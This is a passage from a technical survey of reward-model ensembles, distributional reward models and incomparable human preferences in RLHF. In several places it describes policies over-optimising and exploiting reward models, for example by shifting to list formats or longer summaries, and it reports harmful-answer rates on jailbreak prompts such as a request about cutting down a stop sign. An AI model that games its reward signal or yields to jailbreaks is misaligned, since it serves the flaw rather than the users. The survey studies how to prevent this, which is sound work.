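Such penalties make sense when the ensemble members disagree because of error. Banerjee and colleagues simulate a choice among three options whose estimated rewards are noisy to different degrees. A policy that ignored the noise did worse than choosing uniformly at random in 39% of runs, and one that accounted for it did so in 0.15%. Each option has a true reward, so a complete ranking exists and caution helps to find it. The penalty is harder to justify when the disagreement is between people. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward wherever human annotations vary. An answer that divides people is then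 treated as worse, although each of them may have a settled view of it.

The spread of an answer's scores also does not show which pairs the members disagree about. A and B each have a variance of 0.16, and so does an exact copy of A. The members disagree about the order of A and B, but each gives A and its copy identical scores. To find the disagreement, a developer has to compare the two answers within each model before combining scores across models.

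### A unanimity rule

Wang proposes an ensemble of several reward models that are largely alike but put slightly different weights on the objectives. If every model scores one option higher, the system prefers that option. If every model scores two options the same, it is indifferent. If the models disagree, it reports a hard choice.

The idea comes from *Degrees of Commensurability and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2022), in which Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz extend Rabinowicz's earlier account of permissible preferences. They compare the permissible rankings to members of a jury, and suggest that a person who feels torn is like someone with a divided jury in their head. Wang uses reward models as the jurors.

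Ensembles in machine learning usually combine their members' outputs by voting, but majority voting would not work here because it can produce a cycle. If three models rank x, y and z in the orders xyz, yzx and zxy, then two of the three put x above y, two put y above z, and two put z above x, as in the voting paradox that Hájek and Rabinowicz have in mind. Requiring unanimity rules out cycles, because any cycle would have to appear in every model's own ranking, and a ranking cannot contain one.

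Wang says the design satisfies the small-improvement test, and the two-member ensemble above passes it. The members rank A and B differently, and they still rank A+ and B differently even though both score A+ above A. Each member gives an exact copy of A the same score as A. The much better answer at (9, 6) scores 7.2 and 7.8, so it beats B under both members.

Neural networks in a trained ensemble, unlike the models in this example, will almost never give exactly equal scores to two answers that differ only by a synonym. The tiny differences may favor one answer in some models and the other answer in the rest. Under the rule, the pair would then count as a hard choice even though the reader is indifferent. A developer could count two answers as equal when every model scores them within some small margin of each other. Unlike a margin on a single reward, this would not make A and B equal,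 because each model separates them by 0.8. But a long enough series of imperceptible changes would still link two clearly different answers, with each step counted as equal to the next.

The rule does less well at distinguishing incomparability from uncertainty. Two models may disagree because both weightings are acceptable, or because one model has scored the answers wrongly. Wang contrasts the ensemble with robust optimisation, which looks for a choice that performs well across a range of possible values. According to Wang, robust optimisation uses a continuous range of weights and assumes that one is correct, whereas the ensemble uses separate, precise weightings and assumes that no single one is correct. The first difference does not affect the ranking, since the weights 0.4 and 0.6 give the same unanimous verdicts as the whole range between them. The second concerns what the weights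 mean, which cannot be determined from the scores alone.

A developer could distinguish the two sources of disagreement by varying them separately. Suppose several models estimate the candour and kindness of each answer, and the developer applies both weights to every estimate. If the two weights rank the pair differently under every estimate, the pair is incomparable whichever estimate is right. If A scores higher at both weights under one estimate and B scores higher at both under another, the developer is uncertain about a pair that may well have a winner. If one estimate has A at (6, 2) and another has it at (9, 2), A and B are unranked under the first, but A is ahead at both weights under the second. The developer would then be uncertain whether the pair is incomparable, and better estimates of A's candour would resolve that uncertainty.

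The system can preserve the incomparability by reporting that the choice is hard, but it still needs a rule for what to do next. A problem arises earlier, in training, because standard reinforcement learning requires a reward number for each answer and the unanimity rule supplies only comparisons. The rule is easier to apply when a developer samples several answers and chooses among them, because the system can discard every answer that another one beats unanimously and keep the rest.

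Wang proposes the ensemble as a concept and does not test it. Wang expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model, and leaves open when it would be worth using. Someone also has to decide which weights are permissible, and Wang's doubts about having raters or experts label incomparable pairs apply equally to whoever makes that decision.

### Why the scale of each model matters

Unanimity is unaffected by the scale of each model's scores, an advantage over averaging that does not depend on any view about values. Suppose one model scores A above B by 1, and another scores B above A by 0.5. The mean difference (A minus B) is +0.25, so the average favours A. If the second model's scores are all multiplied by 4, it ranks every pair as before, but its difference becomes −2, so the mean difference is −0.5 and the average favours B. The unanimity rule gives a split both times, because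 it uses only the direction of each difference.

Multiplying a reward by 4 changes a Bradley-Terry model's predictions. A difference of 0.5 in B's favour means that raters pick B 62% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. The comparisons therefore determine a scale for each model, but that scale partly reflects how consistently the raters chose. If two groups care equally about their favourite virtues but one rates more carelessly, the careless group's model will have smaller differences, and averaging the models will give that group's values less influence.

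The zero point causes a separate problem. A Bradley-Terry model's predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves them unchanged. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the median and minimum of several models' scores are therefore meaningless unless the models share a zero point. Suppose the first model gives A and B scores of 1 and 0, and the second gives them 0 and 0.5. The lowest score is 0 for both answers, so they tie. If we add 10 to both of the second model's scores, the lowest scores are 1 for A and 0 for B, so A wins. If we add 10 to the first model's scores instead, the lowest scores are 0 and 0.5, so B wins. Eisenstein and colleagues address this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero.

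Adding a constant to a model's scores for a prompt does not change how the mean ranks the answers, because the constant cancels out. It does not change the unanimity rule's verdicts either, since they stay the same under any transformation that preserves each model's order. But the verdicts still depend on the scales used inside each model. If a developer scored kindness out of 100 instead of 10 and kept the weights at 0.4 and 0.6, kindness would dominate both models, and both would rank B above A.

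### What disagreement in an ensemble measures

The main objection to reading an ordinary ensemble as a set of admissible utilities is that its members disagree because of estimation error rather than incomparability. They are trained with different seeds on the same data to estimate the same quantity. More data should therefore reduce their disagreement, but it should not make an incomparable pair comparable.

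Forced choices make the problem worse. A reward model fitted to the reader's forced choices puts B clearly between A+ and A, and with enough data every member of the ensemble will learn this ranking, whatever its seed. The unanimity rule will then produce two preferences that the reader does not have, for A+ over B and for B over A. With little data, the ensemble might by chance have left both pairs unranked.

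The early experiments with ensembles fit this account. Coste and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters so that they could measure the true reward. In one version of the training data, they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate the rate at which human raters disagree. The ensemble members' scores varied much more from the start in that version. The gold model gives each answer one number, so no two answers were incomparable, and the extra variation came from the label errors.

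The ensembles worked well for their intended purpose. Coste and colleagues had a policy generate up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and returned the one with the highest combined reward. The ensembles improved the gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean eventually over-optimised, but selecting by the lowest score or with a variance penalty did not. When they trained the policy by reinforcement learning, these two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and combining them with a small penalty for moving away from the original policy removed it. A single reward model required a penalty twenty times as large.

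Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a more mixed conclusion. Their 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But on both tasks with human comparisons, two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often. All the models had learned from the same human judgments, so changing the random seed was enough to change the choice. On a summarisation task, answers chosen by an ensemble of differently pretrained models beat those of the original policy 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 85.3% for the average single model.

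The members also shared errors. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of a chatbot's answers were in list format, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the training rewarded factual consistency, summaries instead became shorter and included fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues found that all the members gave higher scores to these changes, so combining their scores could not prevent them. A unanimity rule would also fail, because the members' shared error would produce a clear preference for lists.

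More recent work mostly treats disagreement as a sign of limited data. In Banerjee and colleagues' ensemble, the ten heads gave noticeably different scores to the same answer, with a median variance above 3 on each of four benchmarks. The difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores also varied substantially, so the heads did not differ only in their zero points. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to limited data and randomness in training. The heads all used the same frozen language model, so fully separate models would probably differ more.

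*RewardUQ* compares several kinds of ensemble with other methods, and treats the spread as uncertainty from limited feedback. No method was best throughout, and the choice and size of the starting model mattered most. Every test pair has a recorded winner, so the comparison cannot show whether spread tracks incomparability. *RewardUQ* also counts a model as confident about a pair only if the two answers' ranges of plausible scores do not overlap. The ensemble of two weightings would therefore count as unsure about A+ and A, although both members score A+ higher.

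Two other results suggest that model disagreement and human disagreement are different quantities. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) measures uncertainty by the spread across an ensemble and by how close a model's predicted probability is to 0.5, and finds that each measure provides information the other lacks. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) compares 11 indicators of difficulty across 29 models and finds that data difficulty and annotator disagreement behave quite differently. If the same is true of reward models, a wide spread would be a poor guide to where people disagree, and an even worse guide to where a single person has no ranking.

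Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a limit that applies whatever model a developer trains. They describe the answers to a comparison with three quantities:

- μ, the overall lean towards one option, from −1 to 1
- τ, the persistent disagreement, which measures how much stable differences between raters affect their answers
- α, the share of answers that would be "neither" if the form allowed it

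When raters are anonymous and must name a winner, and those who would say "neither" choose by a fair coin flip, the data determine only μ. An even split between A and B could come from identical raters who each answer at random, from two equal camps with firm and opposite preferences, or from raters who have no preference. An ensemble's spread cannot distinguish these populations because its training data do not. A developer can distinguish them only by making assumptions about how different comparisons relate to each other, as the small-improvement test does.

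Two changes to data collection supply the missing quantities. The first is to ask the same rater the same question twice. The rate at which two different raters disagree, minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer, equals τ/2. With two firm camps, different raters disagree half the time and nobody disagrees with themselves, so τ = 1. The second is to let raters decline to pick a winner, which measures α directly. Saravanan and colleagues tested both changes on simulated raters, trying to identify whether each comparison required averaging out noise, personalising the system or asking further questions. Forced choices alone did little better than chance, and the results were reliable only when repeated questions were combined with an option to decline.

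Asking the reader the same question repeatedly would not reveal that they find the options incomparable. The reader chooses at random and picks A half the time, so two answers from this reader disagree as often as answers from two such readers, and τ is zero. In the data, the reader looks like a careless rater with no stable view. Allowing the reader to decline would help, but α also includes ties and refusals, so a developer would still need the small-improvement test or a separate label to identify incomparability.

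### Letting each comparison select a reward function

If no single reward function satisfies all the raters, a developer can look for several that each satisfy some of them. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) propose a way to do this, Pareto-Optimal Preference Learning, in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*. "Hidden context" is anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data, such as which group a rater belongs to. The method treats each comparison as a separate objective. A reward function passes a comparison if it scores the chosen option higher, and it is Pareto optimal if no other function passes all the same comparisons and at least one more.

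Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, if the data contain no noise, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto optimal in this sense. They reason that a policy that did at least as well on every comparison and better on one would serve the group better than its own best policy. The theorem does not imply that every Pareto-optimal policy is the best one for some group.

To find such functions, the method starts with a random collection of candidates and applies lexicase selection, a technique from evolutionary computing:

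1. Put the comparisons in random order.
2. Discard every candidate that fails the first comparison, then every remaining candidate that fails the second, and so on. If all the remaining candidates fail a comparison, skip it.
3. Stop when one candidate is left or the comparisons run out, choosing at random if several remain. Copy the winner into a new collection.
4. Repeat with a new order until the new collection is full, then add a little random noise to every member and start again.

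The novelist's answers show why this preserves disagreement. Suppose the data contain three comparisons from different raters: A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+. These form a cycle, so no reward function can satisfy all three. Three candidate reward functions put weights of 0.4, 0.48 and 0.6 on candour. The one at 0.4 satisfies the first and third comparisons, and the one at 0.6 satisfies the first and second. The one at 0.48 scores A+ at 4.16, B at 4.08 and A at 3.92, so it satisfies only the first.

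The candidate at 0.6 wins if "A over B" comes before "B over A+" in the random order, and the candidate at 0.4 wins otherwise. The compromise at 0.48 never wins. It ranks B between A+ and A, which is the ranking that a single Bradley-Terry model learned from the reader's choices. The unanimity rule, applied to the two winners, puts A+ above A and leaves the other pairs unranked, which is the reader's ranking.

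Noise is a greater threat to this method than to averaging. Suppose a rater picks A over A+ by mistake. That comparison becomes an objective, and whenever it comes first in the random order, it eliminates every candidate that ranks A+ higher. A candidate that ranks A higher, for instance because it slightly penalises candour, may survive. The unanimity rule would then no longer rank A+ above A, the one verdict that everyone shares. The method cannot distinguish a mistaken comparison from one that reflects a small group's values. The selected functions are also Pareto optimal only relative to the candidates available at the time, and Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues leave open when the final set is optimal among all possible functions.

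The options in their first experiment were numbers between 0 and 1. Two equally large groups gave each number below 0.8 a value equal to the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, one group gave each number a value of twice the number, and the other gave it zero. The researchers trained two methods on unlabelled comparisons from both groups, then used a sample from each group, 2% of the size of the training set, to pick a function for that group. Pareto-Optimal Preference Learning had produced a suitable function for both groups. The alternative, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, samples reward functions according to how well they explain all the comparisons together under a Bradley-Terry model. It had produced a suitable function only for the group that liked high numbers.

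In two experiments, the method learned policies directly instead of reward functions. In a grid world, an agent could reach its goal through either of two doors, and each group preferred a different door. The method produced policies for both groups, while repeated training with an ordinary preference-learning loss produced suitable policies for only one. In simulated robot tasks, one group cared about speed and the other about slow, safe movements. Over ten random seeds, the method tended to find better policies for each group and better compromises between them.

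The last experiment used the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2 and human comparisons that mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues evolved 1,000 versions of a reward model's final layer over 100 generations, then sampled 100 of them. They measured how often the reward was higher for a harmful answer to a "jailbreak" prompt, which is designed to elicit such an answer, and how often it was higher for the more helpful of two answers to a harmless prompt.

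| Reward | Harmful answer scored higher | More helpful answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| One model, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One model, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One model, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bayesian set, mean | 28.3% | 67.5% |
| Bayesian set, 10th percentile | 27.8% | 50.4% |
| Pareto-optimal set, mean | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| Pareto-optimal set, 10th percentile | 15.0% | 65.7% |

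The Pareto-optimal set scored about two points lower on helpfulness than one model trained on all the data, but made considerably fewer harmful errors. A cautious version of a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of rewards for each answer, did slightly better, with a harmful error rate of 13.4% and a helpfulness score of 66.2%. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues object that such models do not preserve information about which group a reward came from.

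These results show how well the set serves two known goals, but not that it preserves incomparability. The researchers remove incomparability in the language-model experiment by reducing each answer's 100 scores to a single number, either the mean or the 10th percentile. Taking the mean would also remove it in the first experiment, where the two groups' utilities for any number average to that number. One group values 0.9 at zero and the other at 1.8, so the mean ranks 0.9 above 0.7, although the two functions together leave that pair unranked.

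Averaging also brings back the problem of scale. Before combining the functions, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues subtract each one's median reward, which aligns their zero points but not their units. A function with larger reward differences between options therefore has more influence on the mean, even though selection depended only on how each function ordered the options.

To use the set for personalisation, the developer picks a function from it that fits a few of a user's comparisons. This is reasonable if each user has a complete ranking and users only disagree with one another. But a single function would give the novelist's reader a preference between A and B, and a few forced choices would determine which. The developer also cannot tell from the set whether its members represent several people with firm views or one person with no fixed weights, because both can produce the same comparisons.

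A developer could instead keep all 100 functions and apply the unanimity rule. One function kept because of a mislabelled comparison could then block a verdict that the other 99 supported. Larger sets would make this worse. If each function independently has a 5% chance of ranking a clear pair wrongly, five functions all rank it correctly 77% of the time, but fifty do so only 8% of the time. Requiring 90% agreement would allow for some errors, but the share of functions on each side depends on how often lexicase selection copied each kind, and it tends to copy functions that do well on more combinations of comparisons. The threshold could discard a small group's firm objection as easily as a labelling mistake.

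## Distributional and uncertainty-aware reward models

An ensemble stores several complete reward functions, whereas a distributional reward model is a single network that outputs a probability distribution over reward for each answer. An answer that some raters love and others dislike gets a wide distribution, and one that everybody finds passable gets a narrow one. Researchers developed these models to represent disagreement between people. The models cannot represent one person's inability to rank two answers, because a separate distribution for each answer leaves out information needed to compare them.

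### Hidden context and the Borda count

The idea came from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which studied what ordinary reward models do when people disagree. The paper introduced the term "hidden context", which Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues later took up. The term covers who the rater is, which objective the rater had in mind, and passing lapses of judgment. The paper's example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of the students who give feedback come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to score information about the grant low, which benefits the majority slightly but may mean that students who need the grant never hear of it.

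Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model settles such disagreements by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by the average share of comparisons they win. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair comes up equally often. Suppose three raters rank three answers in the order x, y, z, and two raters rank them y, z, x. Answer x wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other answers, so its average is 60%. Answer y wins 40% against x and 100% against z, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore ranks y above x, although most raters prefer x. Without z in the data, it would rank x above y. The three raters who favour x could also put it first by claiming to rank z above y, which would lower y's average to 40%.

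The same rule explains the ranking fitted to the choices of the novelist's reader, whose forced choices came from a shifting weight on candour. A+ wins 81% of its comparisons on average, B wins 44% and A wins 25%, so the fitted model ranks B between the two versions of A. Skipping the reward model does not avoid the problem, because *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that direct preference optimisation also follows Borda count.

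The learned reward puts answers in the same order as their average utilities if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can recover this order from comparisons alone. A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much. The students' votes would be the same whether the grant information was worth a little to the poorer ones or decided whether they could go to college.

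### Two ways to output a distribution

The first version of distributional preference learning gives each answer a bell curve, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If a rater chose answer a over answer b, the training loss is

−log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The second version is categorical. It fixes a list of evenly spaced reward levels and gives each answer a probability for each level. The predicted chance that a beats b is the total probability of all the combinations in which a's level is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. The loss is minus the logarithm of that chance. Both versions treat the two rewards as independent draws.

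The width of these distributions does not measure a shortage of data. It measures how much the utility of an answer varies with the hidden context, so it should remain even after unlimited comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise it for a whole data set with r², the share of the variation in reward that comes from differences between answers:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within an answer)

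A low r² suggests that hidden context matters a lot. In Anthropic's public HH-RLHF data, raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness half and 0.77 on the harmlessness half, but 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical model's r² was also lower on the combined data, at 0.41, compared with 0.63 for helpfulness and 0.53 for harmlessness. Neither model had labels for the two objectives, so the drop came from the conflict between the objectives.

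### The jailbreak experiment

Many jailbreak prompts work by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness. One prompt in the experiment asked for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. A model trained on the combined data gave the harmful answer a higher average reward than the refusal, but also a wider distribution, because raters judging helpfulness would score it very differently from raters judging harmlessness. The refusal had the higher reward at the low end of the two distributions, so Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked answers by the 1st percentile of reward, the value that the reward has only a 1% chance of falling below.

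| Reward model, trained on all the data | Harmful answer scored higher | More helpful answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious categorical version made harmful errors at just over half the ordinary model's rate, but scored two points lower on helpfulness. The improvement came entirely from the caution, because without it both distributional models made more harmful errors than the ordinary one. A developer who knows which objective each rater used can do better on safety by training a separate harmlessness model, so the method is most useful when nobody recorded the objective.

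### Later distributional models

Later work has changed both the shape of the reward distribution and the data used to learn it. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) learns a set of quantiles, the reward values below which given shares of the distribution fall, and proposes using them for risk-aware training.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examined disagreements in two data sets with several raters per comparison. Raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of these pairs, differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, and ambiguous prompts in about a fifth. Factual errors and similar faults in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24%, so most of the disagreement was a matter of taste or interpretation. Ordinary reward models still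 favoured one answer about as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs where raters agreed.

Zhang and colleagues then trained their own mean-and-variance model on every rater's label, including ties and whether a preference was slight or significant. They measured how well each model identified divisive pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On MultiPref, an ordinary reward model scored 0.46, the original mean-and-variance training 0.55 and the new training 0.62. The original version also predicted individual preferences poorly, with 53% accuracy against 66% for the other two. The predicted variance carries information about disagreement, but it is far from reliable for detecting divisive pairs.

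If raters only compare answers, the scale of the standard deviations is also arbitrary. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. They fix the scale by also asking whether each answer passes two quality thresholds. If an answer has an 84% chance of passing a threshold at 0 and a 50% chance of passing one at 1, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1. In their experiments, an existing reward model or a language model supplied the threshold labels, so the scale came from that model rather than from the raters.

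A bell curve has one peak, but the reward distribution for an answer that divides people into two camps should have two. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. The network refines random noise step by step into a reward, and repeated runs produce a sample from a distribution that can have any shape. On answers that several people had rated, the distributions had more distinct peaks when the raters disagreed more. By default, however, the system averages the samples into a single number. When the data contain only comparisons, the developers also have to invent reward targets, placing the chosen answer a fixed distance above the rejected one. The distance between peaks is then weak evidence of how strongly anyone felt.

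### What separate distributions leave out

None of these changes helps compare two answers. Suppose a reader has two admissible utilities, and consider two cases for answers X and Y.

| | X, first utility | X, second utility | Y, first utility | Y, second utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Case 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

In case 1, Y scores higher under both utilities, so the unanimity rule ranks Y above X. In case 2, X scores higher under the first utility and Y under the second, so the two are incomparable. But if the utilities have equal weight, X's distribution is an even chance of 1 or 3 in both cases, and Y's is an even chance of 2 or 4. Any rule based only on the two distributions must give the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. A reward vector avoids this problem because it shows which score belongs to which utility.

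A model that treats the two rewards as independent would predict that Y beats X 75% of the time. If the reader picks one of the two utilities at random for each forced choice, Y actually beats X 100% of the time in case 1 and 50% in case 2. Training on these choices would push the model towards different distributions in the two cases. It could match the data for a single pair, but the learned distributions would no longer describe the reader's utilities.

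With four answers, independent reward distributions of any shape can fail to reproduce the reader's choices. Suppose A+ and B+ are slightly improved versions of answers A and B. The reader always picks A+ over A and B+ over B, but sometimes picks B over A+ and sometimes A over B+. For independent rewards to put A+ above A every time, A's whole distribution must lie below A+'s, and likewise for B and B+. By Rabinowicz's argument against ranges of scores, either B would then never score above A+ or A would never score above B+, which contradicts the reader's choices.

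The missing information is how the rewards of two answers vary together. Their correlation is +1 in case 1, where they rise and fall together, and −1 in case 2, where they move in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues do include a correlation during training, on the grounds that raters judge similar answers similarly. They set it from the share of raters who called the pair a tie, so it can never be negative, and they drop it when they use the model. This method is backwards for a reader who marks incomparable answers as ties, because the more often the reader declines to choose between a candid answer and a kind one, the higher it sets the correlation between their rewards.

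### Keeping whole reward functions

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues criticise distributional models for a related loss of information, the failure to track "persistent annotator identity". Suppose an agent passes through two of three states. States 1 and 2 are each worth 1 to one group and 0 to another, and state 3 is worth 0 to the first group and 1 to the second. Passing through states 1 and 2 gives the first group 2 and the second group 0, while passing through states 2 and 3 gives each group 1. A model with a separate distribution for each state cannot distinguish the unfair route from the fair one, because every state has the same distribution, 0 or 1 with equal probability.

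Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues think that this does not matter for fine-tuning a language model on single answers, since the risk of one answer depends only on its own distribution. They are right about risk, but comparing two answers requires more than each answer's distribution, as X and Y show. To determine whether anyone would prefer X to Y, a model must match the scores that belong to the same person, or to the same utility within one person.

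A joint distribution over whole reward functions would record which scores belong together. Each function scores every answer and has a probability. In case 1, one function would score X at 1 and Y at 2, and another would score X at 3 and Y at 4, so a program could tell that both favour Y. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, learn a distribution of this kind. They require pairwise calibration, which means that if 70% of raters prefer one answer to another, functions with a total probability of 70% should rank it higher. Finding an exact solution is NP-hard even for a single prompt, but they prove that a set of about 1/ε functions can always keep the average squared error below ε. In practice, they train reward models one after another, each on the error that the earlier ones leave.

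Anonymous comparisons do not determine which functions belong in the set. Suppose half the raters in one population rank three answers x, y, z and the other half rank them z, y, x. In a second population, half rank them y, x, z and the other half z, x, y. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, but y is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of half the raters in the second. According to Saravanan and colleagues, Chidambaram and colleagues (2025) showed that richer feedback, such as rankings of more than two options, can identify the different kinds of rater where two-way comparisons cannot.

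This ambiguity doesn't affect the unanimity rule, which depends only on whether any function disagrees. In an exactly calibrated set, at least one does whenever raters disagree. Approximate calibration matters more, because the average error can be small even when the set leaves out a small group entirely. Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove functions that disagree unusually often with the population while keeping the rest nearly calibrated. This protects against extreme views, but it can turn a split into a unanimous verdict.

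### Four sources of spread

A joint distribution still does not show why its reward functions differ. A model's rewards for an answer can spread out for at least four reasons: the developer has too little data, raters make careless mistakes, people hold firm but different preferences, or a single person's values do not settle the matter. Each cause calls for a different response, but ordinary comparison data mix them together.

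More comparisons of the same kind should remove the spread due to the first cause, such as the spread across an ensemble trained with different seeds, but not the spread due to the other three. The width of a distributional model's predictions mixes those three. Siththaranjan and colleagues count both random errors of judgment and differences between people as hidden context. A reader who picks a new weight for every forced choice adds to the width in the same way.

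Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish between careless raters, groups with firm, opposing preferences, and raters with no preference. All three populations can produce the same data, so no test on those data can identify the real population better than guessing.

Asking raters the same question again reveals groups with firm preferences but can miss incomparability altogether, because a rater who always resolves hard cases by choosing the more candid answer will look like a firm supporter of candour. Even if raters can decline to choose, a declined comparison could reflect a tie or a refusal rather than incomparability. Saravanan and colleagues also caution that stable disagreement may come from different readings of the instructions rather than different values.

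To isolate the fourth cause, a developer therefore has to ask the same rater repeated questions, let them decline to answer, and run the small-improvement test. Even then, the rater may just be uncertain about how much candour matters.

Saravanan and colleagues give a formula for how many answers guarantee the correct diagnosis. With the values in their simulations, it requires about 9,000 repeats of a single comparison at 95% confidence. The guarantee is very conservative, and the simulations used at most 64 repeats per comparison, but even 64 is far more than the three to five raters per pair in HelpSteer2. A reward model would therefore have to learn the pattern from a small, carefully studied sample and generalise it to other prompts.

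### Pooled judgments that no single reward can fit

Disagreement between people can also make the pooled data inconsistent with any scalar reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers, in which two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This would happen if the raters were split equally between the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, as in the voting paradox, even though every rater has a complete ranking. In a Bradley-Terry model, a two-thirds majority requires a reward gap of log 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) would therefore have to add up to about 2.08, but they always add up to zero, so no scalar reward fits.

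More detailed models do not solve this. A reward model scores answers through an embedding, a list of features that a language model extracts from the text. If the embedding omits a feature that distinguishes the first answer from the third, both get the same reward, and the model cannot learn that raters prefer the third. If the embedding includes the feature, the model can distinguish all three answers but cannot fit the cycle. Dong and colleagues prove that the excess training loss is exactly the sum of two parts, one from features the embedding omits and one from inconsistencies it exposes. In experiments on synthetic data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the first part fell and the second rose as the embedding became more detailed, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A coarser embedding avoids the cycle only by treating different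 answers as equal, which for an incomplete ranking is a form of collapse.

Some distributional models can represent a cycle. Suppose three answers have independent rewards, with the first equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. A categorical model could learn these distributions, but a mean-and-variance model could not represent the cycle, because the answer with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Even the categorical model cannot produce a cycle in which each answer beats the next two-thirds of the time, because three independent rewards can reach only about 62%. A joint distribution over the three groups' rankings reproduces the two-thirds exactly.

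A single reward can fail to fit preferences even when they contain no cycle. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines a measure over triangles of answers that is zero exactly when a Bradley-Terry reward fits the preferences. For example, no such reward fits the triangle of A+, A and B if raters clearly favour A+ over A but split evenly between B and each of the other two. A developer could use such triangles to find where in ordinary data a single reward misrepresents people, but they would not show whether the cause was one person's incomparable values or disagreement between people.

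### Turning a distribution back into a ranking

Standard reinforcement learning needs one number per answer, so developers usually compress the distribution before training the policy. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual cautious methods are versions or approximations of one formula:

effective reward = −β × log( average of exp(−reward/β) )

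This approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest possible reward as β approaches zero. For a bell curve, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues tested on ensembles. With other shapes, subtracting that penalty can give a value below the lowest possible reward. For X, which is worth 1 or 3, a β of 0.25 gives 2 − 2 = 0.

With β = 1, the formula gives X an effective reward of 1.57 and Y an effective reward of 2.57. Y's distribution is X's shifted up by one, so Y is one point ahead at every β and every percentile. All these rules therefore rank Y above X in case 2, where the reader has no ranking.

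Whether that is a mistake depends on what the two utilities represent. If the reader has a complete ranking, the developer may think it equally likely to follow either utility. In case 2, Y is then worth 3 on average and X is worth 2. As long as both utilities use the same unit, choosing Y is the standard expected-utility decision, and the developer can still ask the reader for more information when a mistake would be serious. But if both utilities are admissible and neither is the true one, the reader has no complete ranking to estimate, and averaging adds a preference between X and Y that the reader doesn't have.

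Averaging is also right for careless mistakes, which tend to cancel out. Penalizing spread is wrong for them because it would lower the scores of answers that are merely hard to judge, such as a long technical explanation. A penalty makes more sense when data are scarce and the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. Hahami and colleagues therefore require the variance to track the model's epistemic uncertainty. The width in distributional preference learning is designed to measure something else, so it should not be used in their formula.

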